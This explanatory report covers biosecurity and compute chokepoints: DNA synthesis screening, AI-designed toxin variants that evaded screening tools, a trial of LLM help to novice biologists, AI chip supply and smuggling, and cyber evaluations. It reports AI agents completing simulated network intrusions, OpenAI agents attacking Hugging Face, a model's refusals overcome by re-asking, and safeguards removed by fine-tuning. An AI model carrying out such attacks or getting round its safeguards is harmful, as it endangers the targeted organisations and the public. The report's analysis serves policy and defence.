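Screening began as a voluntary practice, and some companies skip it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

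If the two figures are independent, and the world only just meets them, 72% of companies would both screen and catch the sequence. A malicious buyer who chose a company at random would get past 28% of the time, but one who knew which companies did not screen would get past every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore add a condition they call strategic ambiguity, which requires that a bad actor cannot easily tell which provider might let an order through. Certification makes this condition harder to meet, because honest laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list of those suppliers would help a bad actor find the uncertified ones.

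Benchtop synthesisers leave a different kind of gap because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order unless the machine is built to send it to one. The owner still has to buy the machine and the chemicals it uses, but the chemicals only indicate how much DNA the laboratory is making, and the danger depends on which DNA it makes. Controlling only the sale would be like counting AI chips without recording what they compute.

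### Can AI disguise a dangerous sequence?

Software that looks for resemblance might miss proteins redesigned with AI. AI design tools can propose a protein that has a different sequence from a natural one but may fold into a similar shape and do the same thing. In October 2023, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft began to test whether these proteins would get past screening. The team kept the weakness secret for two years while suppliers worked on repairs, then published its results in *Science* in October 2025.

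The team worked entirely on computers. It generated roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. It then ran the corresponding DNA through four screening tools and used other software to estimate which variants were likely to keep the original protein's function.

The tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins, but their results on the variants differed widely. In *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, the security expert Schneier quotes an account in which two tools did fairly well, one gave mixed results and one let most of the variants through. The news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reported that the worst tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. Developers then updated three of the four tools.

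Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, after the updates, the tools detected on average 97% of the variants the team judged more likely to work. The average over all variants was 72%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The 97% figure is the better guide to the danger, since a variant that doesn't fold properly is probably harmless. But it relies on the team's computer predictions about which variants work. If those predictions are poor, some of the unflagged designs could be dangerous, or many of the flagged ones might not work.

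Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig made that criticism in heise's *Study*, a German news report on the experiment. She added that producing such a protein on purpose still takes a lot of expertise. Gunnar Schröder of the Jülich research centre was more worried because far more scientists can use these design tools now than a few years ago.

A later laboratory test was somewhat reassuring. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made redesigned versions of harmless proteins as stand-ins for toxins. Their results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to change a protein so that it avoids detection by the updated software but still works. Toxins may behave differently from the stand-ins.

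The same group returned to the problem in July 2026 with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether the updated tools could still recognise redesigned sequences from short pieces alone. Two of the four tools needed no further changes. The suppliers of the other two had to improve them, one because it missed too many dangerous pieces and the other because it raised too many false alarms.

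For this result, the researchers tested only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, so they learned whether cutting up a detectable sequence hides it, but nothing new about the sequences that had escaped detection. Several of them work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, but they acknowledge that the existing software will fail if design tools learn to make working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. They say that today's design tools are largely incapable of this, and that no replacement software that predicts what a sequence does is ready for use.

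Schneier is not optimistic about this arms race. His pessimism seems reasonable about software that flags sequences for resembling known threats, but less reasonable about DNA synthesis as a chokepoint. Someone still has to turn any design into DNA, and a synthesis company can question a customer whose sequence it does not understand.

### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, a 2024 framework tied DNA screening to federal research funding. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed that deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, the old standard was due to change on 13 October 2026. Instead of flagging sequences that resemble known threats, it would flag those with a dangerous function. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance promised to companies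 had still not appeared.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that campaigns for wider screening, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening tools, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

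The policy treats benchtop machines more strictly than the 2024 framework did, which covered only their sale. A machine must now refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The check therefore happens when someone requests a particular sequence, as it would at a DNA company.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for up to five years. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no duty under the policy, and a supplier that serves only these customers can save money by not screening. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding, so the policy will stop them mainly if suppliers decide to screen every customer because it is simpler than running two systems.

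Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and ensure the combined bill also covers resellers and the makers of benchtop machines.

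| Measure | Is screening mandatory? | Are benchtop machines covered? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Only for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding; in full force from October 2027 | Yes, both the sale and each job |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Would be, if Congress passes them | NTI is asking for a final text that covers their makers |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would be, across the EU | Yes, in the European Commission's proposal |
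| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | No, it is voluntary | Yes, as a recommendation to their makers |

DNA is light and easy to post, so a strict country gains only limited protection if its neighbours are lax. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to adopt it. That is plausible for large exporters, but a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and small companies that sell only in their own country would have no such incentive.

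### Does AI supply the missing skill?

If lack of skill limited Aum Shinrikyo more than scarce materials did, an AI model that taught laboratory skills could remove the more important barrier. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.

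The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the five tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy research. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

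Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three tasks in the core sequence. This difference of one person is not evidence that AI made anyone perform worse.

When growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain a gap of that size. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

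People with AI also got further before they failed, and more people reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps with AI than without it. They had trouble choosing the right DNA pieces and reagents, because the models often made mistakes about these. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do this kind of work teaches it better than reading about it.

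The trial was large for its kind but too small for the success rates it found. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can probably rule out a very large effect on the average novice in mid-2025, but not a moderate one, and it is weaker evidence about the rare determined person than about the average. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

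AI developers had already taken a more cautious view of the same generation of models. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In Anthropic's own test, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A written plan is much easier to improve than laboratory work, which may explain most of the gap between the two results.

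Models have since improved. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, and outranked every human expert who had taken it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer of the sequence errors that held their participants back. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire in July 2026, still found many obstacles to building a bioweapon with AI. One expert told its author that, without intervention, the situation would likely be much riskier a year later.

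The trial did not test whether participants could acquire materials. They chose from a stocked inventory in a laboratory that someone else had built, and nobody screened their orders. Aum Shinrikyo had its materials but lacked the skill. A much better AI tutor might give an attacker that skill, leaving materials as the obstacle, and refusing to supply them would then matter more than it did in 1995. An attacker who paid an automated laboratory to do the bench work would still have to send it instructions, which the laboratory could read before starting.

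## How much AI hardware does a dangerous action need?

An AI model that could teach an attacker laboratory skills has its own physical input, computer chips. Its developer needed thousands of them to train it, but the attacker needs only enough to run one copy, or an account with a company that runs the model for customers. How much hardware a dangerous action needs therefore depends mostly on whether it requires training a new model or running an existing one.

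### Why AI hardware looks easy to control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it a good point at which to govern AI.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that can cover several football fields. Such a site can cost billions of dollars and needs permits, cooling and a very large power supply. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and look up how fast each one works, whereas there is no good unit for measuring scientific talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated: one to three companies dominate several steps.

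All four properties apply to hardware in bulk but not to the AI models trained on it. Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability. They warn that a single copy needs so little compute that it is extremely hard to tell which computers are running it. They also concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer.

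### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the world's only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each weighs about 165 tons and prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make processors that other companies design. Memory makers send TSMC high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and TSMC joins it to the processor. The finished chips go into servers and data centres.

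The shares in this table come from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, both by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

| Stage | Main companies | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | One maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | These three make most of it |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips |
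| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia has over 66% of computing capacity |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | These five own over 70% of AI compute |

Output of AI hardware grows only as fast as the slowest stage of production, which in late 2025 was probably memory. A newcomer could not quickly replace any of the upstream stages, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. If ASML or TSMC refuses a customer, few other companies can supply it.

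Design is a weaker chokepoint than it was. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90%, but that figure leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which now make up a large part of the world's supply. TSMC manufactures those chips as well as Nvidia's. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain in China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents. Even that chain had relied on imported memory and on processors from TSMC.

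An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Google had about 5 million, or a quarter of the total, which implies a total nearer 20 million. Both figures are estimates because chip companies rarely publish their sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end.

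The stock is also growing fast. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is roughly a tenth of the world's stock at the start of the year. This growth adds to the pressure on a developer cut off from new chips, but it also makes an order for a thousand chips now too small to attract much notice.

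### Training a model, running one copy and running many

The hardware needed for training follows from a short calculation:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (useful speed of each chip × running time)

In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

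The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although Epoch AI labels this figure speculative. On the assumptions above, that would occupy 145,000 H100s for 100 days. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Data centers large enough for such runs are hard to miss. Epoch AI estimated that the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and cost $35 billion. By November 2026, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, Colossus 2, held the record for size.

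Memory is the main constraint on running one copy of a model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 18 chips, which would cost about $600,000 at the 2022 release price of $34,000 each. A criminal group could afford these chips and fit them in an ordinary server room. Smaller models need far less hardware. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free software now runs compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

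Running many copies of a model falls in between. Using AI to do the work of a large staff, such as officials who might refuse an unlawful order, would take a lot of compute in total. But unlike chips used in training, the copies don't have to exchange data at high speed, so they could run in many ordinary data centres or on rented machines. An owner who has just finished training a model needs no new hardware for this. The 145,000 chips in the Grok 4 calculation could hold about 8,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and each copy can usually handle many conversations at once.

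The total needed for this is also falling. Epoch AI has an index of how well chips run AI agents, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as speed. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while plain computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents would therefore have missed more than half of the growth in the world's capacity to run finished models.

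Only frontier training, then, clearly requires a large and visible site.

### What running a model can achieve

The best public evidence on what inference alone can do concerns computer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with no passwords. It must find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and copy data from a protected database, in 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. The model runs in a simple agent program with standard hacking tools and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

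In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks results would probably still improve with more than 100 million tokens, so hardware limits performance, though the attack needs far less of it than training does.

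The cost of an attempt is small. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of the four models finished the attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, so its price is weak evidence of what a successful attack would cost.

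Such a run takes little computing. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, uses 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so 100 million tokens take about 4.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train it. One H100 would finish in about three hours at training speed, but it would take longer in practice because chips work less efficiently when a model writes one token after another.

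These simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real company with good security would be harder to attack, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangerous abilities from its cyber results. Someone who wants to make a biological virus still needs a laboratory, however easy it is to get advice, but a computer attack requires almost no physical input besides AI hardware, so suppliers have very little else they could refuse to provide.

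The OpenAI agents that in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran on hardware already in use, so monitoring chip purchases could not have given warning of the attack. Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cheap inference helps defenders too, provided they have a capable model and use it in time.

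### How long the strongest models stay out of reach

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban customers. Those controls don't apply to a model of similar ability that anyone can download, and that model's built-in refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

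The delay before comparable open-weight models appear therefore indicates how long scarce training hardware offers protection. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks that test one skill each, and the higher one from the simulated networks.

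The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI's newer estimate for cyber abilities, from October 2026, is 6 to 7 months. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

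Months are also an awkward unit for measuring how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag can look short just after closed models improve quickly, because the level that open models have reached was the best available until very recently.

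Even on the longer estimates, scarce hardware delays the spread of a given ability by less than about 18 months. Stealing a closed model could remove the delay.

### How fast the need for hardware falls

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. By the calculation above, that means about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. If better methods cut the compute required threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years, and about 1,100 H100s could do the training in the same 100 days. If they cut it sixfold each year, it falls 216-fold, and about 134 would be enough.

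Measured rates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The sixfold rate is just above this range, so it is better read as a fast case than as a forecast.

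| Fall in compute needed each year | H100s needed after three years | Approximate power for the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 1.8-fold | 5,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 3-fold | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 5.3-fold | 200 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 6-fold | 134 | 0.2 megawatts |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, twice the chip's rated power, to allow for servers and cooling. A 41-megawatt site is a substantial data centre. A 1.5-megawatt site could be part of an ordinary one, and a 0.2-megawatt site could be a few rooms in an office building. A group willing to take a year instead of 100 days could do the work of 134 chips with 37.

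Released models give a rough check on these rates. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24, a fifth as much, and scored 146. A fivefold fall in 33 months is about 1.8-fold a year. Since DeepSeek-V3.2 is also much better, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster.

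But figures like these probably overstate how efficient the newer models are. Developers now use older models to write training material for new ones, and the total leaves out the computing behind the older models. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. And a published rate doesn't show what a small group could achieve, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret and some efficiency gains may appear only in very large training runs.

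Better chips, like better methods, reduce the number of chips a group needs. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly fourfold in three years, so the group that would need 1,100 H100s could use about 270 newer chips instead. It could also buy old chips. Epoch AI found that the last leading model trained on a given chip typically appears about four years after the chip's release, when the chip is still in wide use. The 1,100 H100s would be less than one in 13,000 of the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026, measured in H100-equivalents.

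The falling need for compute also undermines rules based on a fixed compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded that threshold, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the stronger Kimi K2.5 did not. Gomes argues that such thresholds suit the developers of the most advanced models but give regulators little control over smaller models that people download and modify.

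### Why the largest owners stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown replied to worries about efficiency by distinguishing two effects of a better training method. More people can afford to reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and those who already have the most hardware can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect).

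If a company has 700,000 H100-equivalents and a group has 1,000, a new method that makes every chip three times as productive still leaves the company with 700 times the group's effective compute. The company is also buying chips faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve about threefold, the effective compute behind the leading models grows about 15-fold a year. Few groups can therefore match the leading models, even as any given ability becomes available to more of them.

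This seems right, and it offers some protection, because the large developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives them and governments time to prepare before others have it. With computer attacks, the owner of the stronger model can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. The lead helps less where defence is slow or expensive. A model that can guide someone through making a dangerous virus remains dangerous after better models exist, and a few months may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

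The reply is less comforting about concentrated power, because the performance effect favours the companies and governments with the largest data centres. With a better method, they can get more capability without buying new hardware.

### Training across many sites

Sastry and colleagues note that developers usually put their training hardware in one place because the chips must constantly exchange data, which is inefficient over long distances. In the standard method, each group of chips works on a different batch of text, and the groups then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is about 2 terabytes. Sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection between two sites takes about 160 seconds, which is far too long if a training step takes 20 seconds.

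The obvious remedy is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains separately for hundreds of steps and then shares only the net change to the model. In their experiments, this cut communication about 500-fold with little or no loss of quality. If each step took 20 seconds and the sites exchanged data every 500 steps, they would train for nearly three hours and then spend less than three minutes sending data.

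In an early public demonstration of distributed training, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents in 2024. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. Large companies can also link several big data centres with fast private cables, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model. Frontier training therefore need not happen in one building, although each of Google's sites was large enough to see.

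To hide the 29,000-chip training run, a developer could in principle split it among 29 sites of 1,000 chips. Each site would draw about 1.4 megawatts, so no single building would stand out. But the developer would still have to obtain 29,000 chips, and would need more power contracts and more landlords and technicians, any of whom might reveal the project. Chip sales are therefore a better place than buildings to look for a large secret project.

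## Have export controls kept AI chips from the buyers they target?

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips away from Chinese companies, mainly because it fears that China would use them for military and intelligence work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, runs these controls. They extend to chips made in Taiwan, because American law also covers foreign goods made with certain American technology.

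The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China. But Chinese companies have still got access to large numbers of them by buying them under licence, buying them from smugglers or renting time on chips in other countries.

### Rules that kept changing

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers slower chips designed to fall just below the limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to more chips, to the Middle East and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

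Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the stricter limits. An H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as an H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. But the H20 has plenty of the fast memory needed to run a finished model, so the limits hindered training models more than running them. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the US government began to require a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

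In January 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set an allocation for each of many countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it took 18 months to issue a replacement. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and several neighbouring countries could buy advanced chips without a licence.

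### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second most advanced chip, and that the US government would collect a 25% fee on the sales, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by having the bureau judge each license application on its merits instead of presuming it should refuse.

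The licence conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers, so that restricted organisations cannot use the chips remotely. Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s. If 85% went to American customers, the limit would allow China to buy up to 850,000, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the limit as still very large.

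In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing record. BIS had approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The chips were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, received approval for a combined 272,000. Former US official Chris McGuire questioned whether anyone had seriously reviewed the national security risk. Commerce replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which has significant security requirements.

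Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but had not received any. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences, according to a company statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Nobody has published a total for deliveries. The 879,000 figure therefore measures how far the US government was willing to relax its control, but it is weak evidence of how much hardware China gained.

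### How many chips did smugglers move?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, from chips that leave lawful supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

The diversion estimate begins with allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. In its simplest form the second step is a division:

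total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI estimates that 530,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate assumes that investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted chips, which implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, less than half of what investigators and reporters have alleged. If the detected share were 10%, the same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if it were 80%, the total would be about 160,000.

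The text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detected share, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Using 60% instead of 80% makes the simple sum about 220,000 instead of 160,000. The two ranges have nearly the same median, so the discrepancy affects the low end of the diversion estimate much more than the middle.

Both ranges are estimates. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also trace the earlier shipments. That is a reasonable argument for a higher detection rate than in drug smuggling, but it isn't enough to determine whether the true rate is 15% or 50%.

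Epoch AI based its resale estimate on evidence from inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of dealers by a plausible volume for each, generally between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

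The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figures put the supply from legal imports and domestic production at about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of all the compute in China at the median estimate, but the share could be as low as a fifth or more than half.

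Two other estimates cover part of the same period. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that work to 2025. The table shows all three estimates, which Epoch AI converted to H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
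|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher largely because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models. The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI built its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Epoch AI's two estimates also share some cases and news reports. Averaging those two narrowed the interval, which is justified only if they tend to be wrong in different ways.

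Two cases that no court has decided, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. A case against a company called Hao Global that ended in a plea deal involved only 1,776 chips.

### A buyer with nowhere to put its servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to the indictment, the defendants directed a front company to order servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly arrived there in April and May 2025 alone. The defendants have not been convicted.

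The indictment calls the buyer Company-1. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors allege that it "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 110 megawatts, so a genuine buyer would have needed a very large building and an equally large power contract. If the allegation is true, a visit to the site or a check of its electricity supply could have shown that Company-1 lacked this capacity.

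BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 at some point, but a long time passed before prosecutors made the allegations public. The people best placed to ask where the servers were going worked for the seller, and prosecutors say that some of them were running the scheme. An order too big for its buyer is a warning that helps only if someone acts on it, as with the list of names that Norwegian customs sent to the police.

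Even people who inspect a site may not check for export violations. A broker who calls himself William reportedly arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to the site, but they went to make sure the equipment was properly installed.
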